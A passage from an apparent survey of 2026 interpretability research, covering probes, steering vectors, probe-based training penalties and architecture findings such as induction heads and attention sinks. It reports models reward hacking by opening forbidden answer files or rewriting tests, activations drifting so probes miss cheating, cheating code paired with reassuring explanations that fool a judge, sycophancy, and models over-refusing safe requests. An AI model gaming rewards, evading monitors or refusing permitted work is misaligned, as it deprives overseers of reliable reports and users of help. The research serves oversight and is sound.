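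One feature shows why the probes did badly on unfamiliar texts. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. The feature had detected the English phrase, although its label suggested that it detected the idea of a living room.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to a real safety product, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on different ones. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and requests that only looked harmful, such as asking for a harmful text in capital letters.

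An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature fit even the training data well. A combination of about 20 features did, but it still did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

They then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower than a probe trained on the original activations. With the retrained autoencoder, the gap was 0.039. The autoencoder had therefore lost some of the information that the ordinary probe used. If these scores are AUCs, as the main results are, the ordinary probe misranks about one in 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the probe on the reconstruction misranks about one in 20.

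This result, together with AxBench and the work by Kantamneni and colleagues, led Smith and colleagues to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They no longer expected sparse autoencoders to transform the field and suspected that it had invested too much in them, though they didn't call them useless. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later offered one possible explanation for the disappointing results, using artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of those features, even though these three designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

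This evidence doesn't count against probes, the simplest of which detected concepts in AxBench at least as well as a language model that read the text and judged whether each concept was present. These probes also take little compute to run, which makes them attractive for monitoring deployed models.

### The defence of feature dictionaries

The most direct reply to AxBench is that it used the wrong features. Jørgensen and Hansen matched autoencoder features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They dropped rare tags, kept features that seemed likely to affect the model's output, and took the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

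Their choice of features probably helped, since the chosen features steered better than random ones even when the researchers used the original automatic labels for both. But the comparison with LoRA is uneven, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the autoencoder on 50 pairs picked because they matched well. The new concepts may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues say they chose it separately for each concept, so a fixed strength can't explain the improvement.

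The case for feature dictionaries is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for and so have no labelled examples. While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because all the questions were in the harmless set. They corrected the data before training. This also improved the linear probe, so the final comparison understated how much the dictionary had helped.

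Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI writing. A feature for punctuation revealed that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. They could have learned the same thing by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. The dictionary is more convenient because it separates patterns that a single probe would blend together, and public websites already provide feature labels for some models. That may save an engineer time, but these studies didn't measure how much.

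Steering is also useful when a prompt would defeat its own purpose. Telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it suspect a test. Anthropic avoided this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a direction for test awareness. That case supports steering but not feature dictionaries, since the best direction came from a pair of prompts. A user can also override a developer's prompt with a cleverly worded message. Steering may be harder to override because it doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction, but AxBench didn't test this.

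Features beat the baselines on at least one task: stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact codes for matching text) in its programs when researchers had few labelled examples. Smith and colleagues consider this task somewhat artificial, because the concept is so simple that an autoencoder can easily capture it.

### Has the ranking changed in 2026?

Prompting still leads in most tests, but the best steering vectors have come closer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested three open models on goals of increasing precision. A broad goal might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to express it through self-directed choices, and an exact one to include the word "self-authored". A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4, again combining the concept, the request and fluency. These are the scores for personality goals on Gemma-2-9B:

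| Method | Broad goal | Narrower goal | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| RePS (a trained vector) | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |

Vectors matched or beat the prompt for the first two kinds of goal but failed when the answer had to contain particular words. Across all the goals for this model, prompting averaged 3.12 and the trained vector averaged 2.56. Adding one direction at every token can make a whole answer more independent in tone, but it is a poor way to get a specific phrase. Xu and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders.

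Heyman and Vandeputte tried to make vectors behave more like prompts. Their method adds a small probe that reads the activation at each token and decides how hard to push there:

h' = h + α × (strength chosen by the probe) × v

They trained it to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt makes, and report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personality tests. If other researchers confirm this, prompting will no longer lead on that benchmark. But the method learns from replies produced by a prompt, so somebody still has to find a prompt that works. Its advantage would be getting the same behaviour more efficiently or more robustly.

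Steering has also come close to fine-tuning on at least one narrow task. *Abstract Activation Spaces* compares the two methods on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, using a reasoning task in which the subject matter should not affect the answer. In English, steering scored 95.0 and fine-tuning 98.6. Steering scored slightly higher than fine-tuning in other widely used languages (85.4 versus 84.6), but lower in less widely used ones (65.3 versus 70.1).

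These studies are from 2026, but most of the models they tested date from 2024 and have fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the results are poor evidence about the much larger models that companies now sell. AxBench gives some reason to expect prompting to do even better on those models, since prompting worked much better on the larger of its two Gemma models than on the smaller.

### Steering as a product

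The public first saw feature steering in May 2024, when Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for a day. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and clamped it far above its normal range. The resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

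This was convincing evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour, but it was a much less impressive way to control a product, because a user could tell an ordinary chatbot to keep mentioning the bridge. Under AxBench's scoring, the steered model would have earned full marks for including the concept but often lost marks for not following the request.

Goodfire's Ember was the main attempt to sell this kind of control. It let developers search for features in a hosted Llama model and turn them up or down through a programming interface. After Goodfire's turn towards training and scientific discovery, adjusting finished models was no longer its main offer. (Using features to guide training is a separate technique with its own evidence.)

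There is no public evidence that many customers ever used Ember to steer models in production, or that any leading AI developer now offers customers a general control for turning features up and down. Anyone who runs an open model can still steer it with free research software such as EasyEdit2. Researchers are interested in such uses, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 papers on locating and changing parts of models to improve them, though this doesn't show that businesses have adopted the methods.

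Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend autoencoders, doubt that feature steering suits production use and call it "controlled damage" to the model. Steering has one commercial attraction: adding a vector takes almost no computation, whereas the model must process a long prompt with every request. But many companies need precise instructions more than a change of tone. A company whose support bot misquotes refund terms needs it to say "30 days", not "60 days", and can put that in a prompt.

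## Can signals from inside a model improve its training?

Training changes a model's weights, so a habit that a developer trains out should stay out, whereas prompts and steering have to be applied every time the model runs. Interpretability could help by showing what a set of training data will teach, or by supplying a reward for behaviour that is hard to check from outside the model. Researchers, many of them at Goodfire, tried both on open models in 2026. Their methods usually changed the behaviour they targeted, and clearly beat simpler methods in one case, which involved flattery that nobody could find in the training data. But some of the best-known results lack the most obvious comparison, and training sometimes ruined the probe that supplied the signal.

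### Probes as a reward for accuracy

Training a model not to make up facts is expensive, because somebody has to check every claim in its answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes. They expected this to work because a model's activations often show that it is uncertain about a claim even when its text sounds confident. The Goodfire team used Google's Gemma-3-12B:

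1. Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the claims and searched the web to check them.
2. The team used Gemini's verdicts to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that Gemma made it up.
3. Whenever that probability was high, the team asked Gemma, in a separate prompt, to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
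4. Two more probes estimated whether a retraction or a correction had dealt with the error. The team multiplied this estimate by Gemma's own ratings of how readable and relevant the text was, and used the result as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The team ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text, so that the probes would be harder to evade during training.

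### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the resulting system makes 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. For every 100 false claims the original makes, the trained model makes about 90 when it runs alone. Inserting its retractions and corrections into the answer as it writes prevents another 35, apparently because the model becomes more cautious once the text contains them. The retractions and corrections also resolve a net 13 of the remaining errors, which leaves 42. This result includes a step in which the system writes 32 candidate responses to each doubtful claim and uses the probes to choose among them, but the system does only slightly worse without it.

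So the trained model on its own accounts for 10 of the 58 points. When the team kept the corrections out of the running text, the total reduction was 31%. Untrained Gemma did about as well when it had the probes and inserted its own corrections, so roughly half of the 58-point reduction seems to need no training. In its funding announcement the same month, Goodfire claimed to have halved a language model's hallucinations. That fairly describes the whole system, with probes running on every answer, but not the model by itself.

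The probes also missed about 44 of every 100 false claims in the test. Of the 56 or so they caught, the model corrected about 12, properly retracted about 20 and mishandled the other 24.

Side effects were small. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other benchmark scores changed by a point or less. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply learned to leave claims out. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text incoherent.

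The strongest argument for the method is its low cost. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade the same responses with web searches would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. They didn't train a model that way, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini's own grades would have produced a better one. The probes also depend on Gemini, because they were trained to predict its verdicts.

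Gemma can also grade responses with little compute, so the team prompted it to rate its own from 1 to 10. When the system chose among 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. The activations evidently held information that Gemma's ratings didn't reflect. A tougher comparison would be a small text-only model trained on the same Gemini verdicts, but the main results don't include one.

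Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools that produced the training labels. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the training rewards that claim and the test counts it as a success. The team audited examples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

A developer can only reward or penalise a habit she knows about. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to predict what a model would learn from a dataset before training on it. They studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with two answers and a label marking the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains the model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so the model may learn from any difference between the two answers.

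The Goodfire team ran a sparse autoencoder over both answers in every pair and grouped features that tended to be active together. For each group of similar prompts, the team then measured how much more strongly a group of features appeared in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones:

effect = average gap for these prompts − average gap for all other prompts

In an invented example, features for flattery are 0.30 stronger in chosen answers than in rejected ones for physics questions, but only 0.05 stronger for other questions. The difference of 0.25 suggests that the model would learn from this data to flatter people who ask about physics. Subtracting the 0.05 matters because chosen answers are often longer and activate more features of every kind.

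The team tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, an open dataset used to train the Olmo models. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%.

Some of the Dolci examples rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. Others rewarded flattery about speculative physics, links on sensitive subjects (which the model then mostly made up) and knowledge of which benchmark a question came from. Ordinary safety tests would have revealed the drop in safety after training. The other patterns would have been harder to notice, because such groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. A language model that read the pairs and summarised the differences might also have found them. The team checked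 its predictions against the results of training but did not compare its method with this simpler one.

### Four ways to stop a model learning a concept

Once developers have found an unwanted concept, they can change the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer has r = 1.0 and s = 0.8, while a plain one has r = 0.8 and s = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the flattering answer's reward drops to 0.6 and the plain one's to 0.75, so training now favours the plain answer.

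In theory, the ideal result of such training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets how strongly training resists moving away from the original model. If the two answers started out equally likely and β is 0.2, the original reward makes the flattering answer 2.7 times as likely as the plain one. The adjusted reward makes the plain answer about 2.1 times as likely as the flattering one.

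Bhalla and colleagues treat four existing techniques as ways of making this same correction:

- Reward shaping uses the formula directly, with s taken from a probe, a feature or a steering vector.
- Activation steering adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training. The concept is then already present, so training has less reason to strengthen it, and the developer removes the added direction afterwards.
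- Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaves the request out when people use the model.
- Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual tokens, that teach the concept.

Prompting and filtering don't require looking inside the model, though some of the team's filters used probes or features to choose what to remove.

The simpler methods were competitive on some tasks. The team rewrote 5% of the training data to teach traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or mentioning goblins. All four methods reduced these traits. Inoculation prompting was among the more consistent, while token filtering was less reliable for broad traits. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best on heavy formatting, such as bold type, emojis and tables. The team counted these formatting habits with a text search, so a developer could probably use the same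 search to decide which tokens to filter.

Penalising one formatting habit with these corrections usually reduced the others as well. The formula assumes that the unwanted concept is independent of everything else the reward measures, but formatting habits aren't independent of one another. Corrections that used scores from sparse autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but also removed less of the targeted one.

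Reward shaping did better on safety. Training on Dolci had made models from 7 to 70 billion parameters more willing to help with harmful requests. Only reward shaping fairly consistently made them refuse harmful requests again without also making them refuse harmless ones. Filtering can at most keep a model from learning a bad behavior, whereas a larger λ can push the model further towards refusing than the data would. The team got no consistent improvement from inoculation prompting here and left it out of the results.

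None of the techniques worked well on the faults tied to particular prompts. The best technique for each fault reduced it on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable. General flattery barely changed even under a heavy penalty. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that Dolci contained too few clearly flattering examples for their methods to act on.

### Flattery that nobody could find in the data

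Goodfire studied flattery again in November, using a different method. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 factual multiple-choice questions, told it that its answers were wrong, and counted how often it gave in. Training on preference data made it give in much more often, but when a language model judged the data, it found flattery in less than 1% of the pairs, and more in the rejected answers than in the chosen ones. Using a probe to remove 30,000 pairs reduced this effect only slightly.

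The likely cause is that, in most of the dataset, a large model wrote the chosen answers and a small model wrote the rejected ones. The large model is more than ten times as prone to this kind of flattery, so a model trained to prefer its answers may pick up the tendency even if no single answer shows it. In that case, there may be no bad examples to delete.

Fel and colleagues instead penalised the model for relying on flattery when it preferred one answer to another. They found a direction for flattery by subtracting average activations, and then calculated

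reliance = (change in the preference per step along the direction) × (strength of the activation along the direction)

The penalty is λ times the square of this number. If the preference rises by 0.3 per step and the activation has strength 2, reliance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. If the preference stops depending on flattery, the penalty falls to zero, even though the model still represents flattery.

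With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo kept nearly all the benchmark gains from preference training and flattered users about as little as it had before that training. The penalty also worked on the 13- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models. The team compared it with preventative steering, a form of activation steering associated with persona vectors (directions in the activations that correspond to character traits). Preventative steering gave moderately good results. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces flattery because the model learns less of everything.

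This is the best evidence so far that internal signals can improve training. The problem arose in a real training pipeline, and the comparison included both serious alternatives and the simple option of training more gently. But Goodfire was testing its own method, and only on one kind of flattery. Reward shaping, the most successful technique on safety in June, failed here, so a developer can't yet assume that a method that fixes one fault will fix another.

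### Penalising a model for peeking at the answers

The November paper's section on cheating attracted the most attention. The team gave the open model Qwen3.5-9B arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They put only a range for the target in the prompt and stored the exact number in a separate file, which they told the model not to open.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded any correct answer, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The team then scored each attempt with a probe for cheating, or with a direction taken from examples of cheating on programming tasks, and lowered the reward for attempts that scored high compared with others in the same group. The model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and eventually solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles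 without opening it. Penalising a random direction had no such effect.

Defining honesty as not opening the file is lenient here, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model could get full marks by learning that pattern, which is arguably another shortcut.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles in which the best move was stored in a file the models were forbidden to read. None of the models had trained on chess. The original model read the file 30% of the time. After ordinary training on the arithmetic puzzles, it did so 99% of the time, while the versions trained with an internal penalty did so at most 0.4% of the time. Those versions solved 48 to 71% of the chess puzzles without reading the file, compared with 26% for the original model. The penalty therefore didn't just teach the model to avoid one particular file.

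But the experiment lacks an obvious baseline, which is to penalise the model whenever it opened the file. The team already measured cheating this way, so the penalty wouldn't have needed a probe. The nearest comparison was to discard attempts in which the model opened the file, which worked in one run out of three. Discarding an attempt only stops training from rewarding it, whereas the probe's score penalised it. A probe would be more useful where no log records the cheating, but these experiments didn't test that.

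Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME) that the models in these tests were roughly 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel told him that Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the probes more accurate.

### Do the probes still work afterwards?

Critics of this kind of training warn that it will teach models to produce activations the probe can't read. Fel and colleagues tested this by running their original probes on the trained models. The results depended heavily on how they used the probe's score in training.

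A developer can use the probe's score only as a reward, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely. She can also let gradients flow through the probe, so that training directly adjusts the activations to lower the score. In the second case, training may lower the score fastest by changing the activations without changing the model's behaviour.

| Behaviour | How the score entered training | Original probe, before and after |
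|---|---|---|
| Peeking | As a reward | 0.98 → 0.87–0.90 |
| Peeking | Gradients through the probe | 0.98 → 0.57 |
| Flattery | Penalty on reliance | 0.98 → 0.93 |
| Harmful answers | As a reward | 0.87 → 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers | Gradients through the probe | 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 |

The figures for peeking are balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on cheating examples and the accuracy on honest ones), and the others are AUC. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both. When the team trained one model through the probe for longer, the AUC fell to 0.30, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones.

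Fitting new probes restored most of the lost performance. For peeking, the new probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every stage of training. For harmful answers, they scored 0.84 to 0.86, close to the original 0.87. Both concepts had moved to new directions but were still easy to find.

A separate group, Libon and colleagues (2026), got a similar result in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They let gradients flow through their probes during training. When they kept a probe fixed while the model changed, the probe's penalty fell to zero but the model stayed harmful. Harmful answers fell sharply when they refitted the probe after every update. The same method raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. New probes fitted after training detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as before.

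A good score from a probe doesn't guarantee a good answer. One of their models, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers to harmful requests were garbled. Goodfire's reward for harmlessness nearly eliminated harmful answers from two small models, but the models also refused 14 to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, their answers turned into moralising or repeated refusals.

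Recalibration also needs labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Goodfire tested its new probes for cheating by running the trained models on attempts that the original model had written. So the trained models still represented cheating when they read it. It is harder to test whether a new probe can catch a trained model's own cheating, which a developer would also want to know and which may take a form that nobody has labelled.

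Sometimes the new probe has to be of a different kind from the old one. Suppose an image model records the background of a photograph in two numbers. Water gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and land gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both backgrounds average (0, 0), so a linear probe can't separate them with a straight line. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for water and −1 for land, and a nonlinear probe can learn to do that.

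Fel and colleagues studied a bird classifier that had learned to rely on the background, because the background always matched the type of bird in its training photographs. The team tried removing the background direction from a middle layer during training, on the same principle as concept ablation fine-tuning, which deletes an unwanted concept from a language model's activations while it trains. After one of the team's removals, a new linear probe for the background scored only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and later layers turned the information back into a form that linear probes could read. When the team penalised reliance on the background at the same layer, the original probe still scored 0.98 or better.

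In a tiny artificial network, frequent recalibration even caused the problem. When the team removed the concept afresh every ten steps or fewer, it shifted into a nonlinear form. With longer gaps, the concept came back in a form that a linear probe could read. Libon and colleagues saw no such shift when they refitted their probes after every update, but a developer who recalibrates often should also check with nonlinear probes.

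The best counter-evidence comes from a study outside Goodfire, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by rewriting the tests. They used their probes' scores only to reduce the reward, the approach that had mostly kept Goodfire's probes working. Most runs still ended in cheating. The model first learned kinds of cheating that the probe had always missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe missed more.

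A second model that judged the programs by reading them did little better, so the danger isn't limited to interpretability. Cheating programs increasingly came with reassuring explanations, which made the judge more likely to accept them. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a monitor's errors only if they are consistent. A probe trained on cheating from the same task did suppress it, and in two other tasks better-designed monitors sometimes kept cheating from rising above its level before training.

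It isn't clear why Goodfire's probes held up better. Opening a forbidden file is a single action at an identifiable moment, so it is probably easier to detect than a test rewritten somewhere in a program. Fel and colleagues also warn that a probe that still works after a short training run can become less effective with longer training.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) provides some support for McGrath's proposal to train with one set of tools and test with another. It describes a programming model trained with a penalty from a simple classifier that counted words. By step 240, the classifier's AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and nearly half of the programs that passed the tests in training were cheating. A monitor that was not used in training still flagged 96% of the cheating programs. However, a word counter is easy to fool, and a second probe that closely resembled the first might not do as well.

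No frontier developer is publicly known to train its models on signals from their own activations. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire analyse its models during training runs, which does not by itself mean rewarding the models for what their activations show. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their probes would keep working under training at frontier scale.

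## Has understanding models led to better architectures and cheaper computation?

Interpretability research on existing models can also help engineers design new ones. The best-documented example is induction heads, which researchers found in small Transformers (the attention-based design behind most large language models) and then used to test rival designs. Other findings have reduced the computation needed to run models. Most of these findings came from simple measurements of attention or activations, and engineers might have reached some of the same designs by trial and error.

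### From a copying circuit to a test

An induction circuit, the pair of attention heads described earlier, continues a pattern that has occurred in the text. After "7 K 2 M 7", it makes "K" more likely to come next, because "K" followed the first "7". This works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in the training data.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such circuits might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. The Anthropic team followed 34 Transformers through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When the team changed the architecture in a way that affected when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted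 too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

For large models, the team had mostly correlational evidence, which it described as preliminary. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a direct test on somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models did no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

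If copying from earlier in the text matters this much, a design that can't do it will probably make a poor language model. Engineers can test whether a design can copy by briefly training a tiny model before they train a full-sized one.

### How the test exposed a weakness

Engineers want alternatives to attention because it compares every token with every earlier one. A text ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a running summary, called the state, and updating it at each token:

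new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state + D × input

The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. But A, B, C and D stay fixed after training, so the model updates its state by the same rule for every token.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know why state-space models were worse than Transformers at language. They borrowed two tasks from the research on induction heads. In the induction task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". These are the percentages of correct answers from models with two layers:

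| Design | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, could neither remember a token that followed a particular event nor compare tokens at different places in the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part holds the last few tokens and shifts them by one place at each step, and another can keep information for the whole text. The layer connects the two by multiplication. For example, in the text "a 2 c 4 a", the model may have to recall what followed the first "a". When it reads "2", the short memory contains the "a" that came just before, so the layer multiplies its representation of "2" by a number close to 1 and stores the result.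 It multiplies its representation of "4" by a number close to 0, because "c" came before it. When "a" appears again, another multiplication releases the stored "2".

This design also lowered perplexity on ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. All the models had about 125 million parameters.

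| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer, for comparison | 20.6 (all layers use attention) | |

Without attention, H3 came within 0.4 points of the Transformer, and the hybrid with two attention layers beat the Transformer by one point. Larger hybrids, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, also beat Transformers of the same size and generated text 2.4 times as fast.

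In the table, the H3 layer by itself was also 3 points better than Gated State Spaces, but the difference was only 0.2 once both designs had two attention layers. An engineer who knew nothing about induction heads could therefore have got most of the benefit by adding two attention layers to the older design. The induction tests do explain why those two layers help so much.

### When the test was too easy

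Poli, Massaroli and colleagues took the approach further in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They assembled "mechanistic design" benchmarks, including recall, counting and simple arithmetic, and made the tasks harder by using longer sequences and more kinds of token. They also listed the properties of attention they wanted to keep: its operations depend on the input, it can connect any two positions, and it needs no extra parameters for longer texts.

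Hyena, an attention-free design, combines gating, which multiplies signals together, with long convolutions, which add up earlier inputs using weights that depend on how far back each one is. On recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena was right 97.2% of the time, while the other attention-free designs all scored below 3%. The designs also ranked in the same order on the small artificial tasks as on a large collection of real text, so the tasks seemed useful for predicting performance.

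At 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a GPT-style Transformer (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1). Poli and colleagues report that it needed 20% less computation to train. It ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but it was slower on sequences shorter than about 4,000 tokens because it used the hardware less efficiently.

Later the same year, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) showed that recall was still a problem. The team, several of whom had worked on H3 or Hyena, trained 17 models with five kinds of architecture. The best attention-free designs were worse than Transformers by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Their Transformer used more recent components than a standard GPT, which may be one reason the gap was clearer than in the Hyena experiments.

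They then sorted the models' errors by token. They picked out tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the same text, provided that the pair was rare in the training data. In "Hakuna Matata means no worries … Hakuna Matata means no", the next "worries" is such a token. These recall tokens made up only 6.4% of the text. For each design, the team calculated

share of the gap = (share of recall tokens × extra error on them) ÷ extra error on all tokens

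For a Hyena model with 158 million parameters, the extra error (in logarithmic units) was 0.84 on recall tokens and about 0.05 overall. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens, so they contributed 0.064 × 0.84 ≈ 0.054, which is the entire gap. On average across the designs, they accounted for 82% of the gap. A Transformer with 70 million parameters did better on recall tokens than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

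Hyena had passed its recall tests because they were too easy. Each sequence contained one question, always in the same place, and the tests used few kinds of token (only 30 in the 131,000-token test). Real text requires many recalls at varying distances and has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues designed a harder task with several questions per sequence, and it reproduced the gap.

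They also explained the gap mathematically. A convolution weights earlier tokens by distance alone. If the answer is 10 tokens back in one sentence and 9 in the next, a filter set to copy from 10 back will get the second wrong. A model built from gates and convolutions can cover more distances by getting wider, but the width it needs grows with the length of the text. Attention finds the matching token wherever it is, so a model that uses it doesn't need to get wider as the text gets longer.

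This suggested adding a little attention, only where recall requires it. Arora and colleagues made fewer than 10% of a model's layers depend on the input in this way, and the model outperformed their Transformer. Hybrids that applied attention only at selected positions closed 97.4% of the gap, and the computation they required still grew more slowly than with full attention.

### What today's hybrids owe to this work

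AI21 Labs, Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba have since released hybrid language models, in which a minority of layers use full attention and the rest carry a running memory. Several use Mamba, a state-space design from 2023. Tri Dao, who helped develop H3 and Hyena, was one of Mamba's two designers, and they also tested it on an induction task. Leading closed developers don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether their models are hybrids.

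The recall test is older than the work on induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to research on memory in 1969 and 1982, and other engineers had used it to test neural networks in the 2010s. Interpretability research on induction heads added a reason to believe that success on such a small puzzle would matter for language. But that research was an incomplete guide, because designs could pass the early tests and still fail on real text. Arora and colleagues discovered this by sorting prediction errors, which required only the models' output probabilities.

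This is still the clearest case in which a finding about a circuit influenced the design of language models. Some people worry that interpretability will speed up AI development through results like this one, which anyone can use.

### Why attention gathers on the first token

Researchers noticed another pattern in trained Transformers: many heads give most of their attention to the first token, even when it is only a marker for the start of the text. The usual explanation involves the softmax function, which turns a head's scores into weights:

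weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens

The weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give zero attention to everything. Suppose three ordinary tokens are irrelevant to a head, and it gives each of them a score of 0. If it could attend only to those three, it would copy a third of its output from each, which would add noise. But if it also gives the first token in the text a score of 5, that token gets 98% of the weight and the other three get about 0.7% each. The head can learn to copy almost nothing from the first token, so the head's output is close to zero. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. Researchers call a token used this way an attention sink.

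This explains why a model's performance collapses as soon as it drops the first tokens from its key-value cache, a failure that had puzzled engineers. The cache stores two lists of numbers for each token in each head: a key, used to calculate scores, and a value, which the head copies. It grows as the model writes, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. In the example, deleting the sink raises the weight of each irrelevant token from 0.7% to 33%.

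*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) proposed a remedy called StreamingLLM, which caches only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. This let existing models process up to 4 million tokens without fine-tuning. A model with 32 layers, eight cached heads in each, and 128 two-byte numbers in every key and value needs about 131 kilobytes of cache per token, so caching all 4 million tokens would take 524 gigabytes. Caching only the first four tokens and the most recent 2,000 takes about 0.26 gigabytes.

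StreamingLLM still discards everything between the sink and the recent tokens. It keeps a chatbot running through a very long session, but it doesn't help the chatbot answer a question about something the user wrote 100,000 tokens ago.

The same paper found that streaming worked better if developers included a special sink token in pretraining. Later designs build the remedy into attention itself. In its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, OpenAI gave each head a learned number that goes into the softmax sum but has no token attached:

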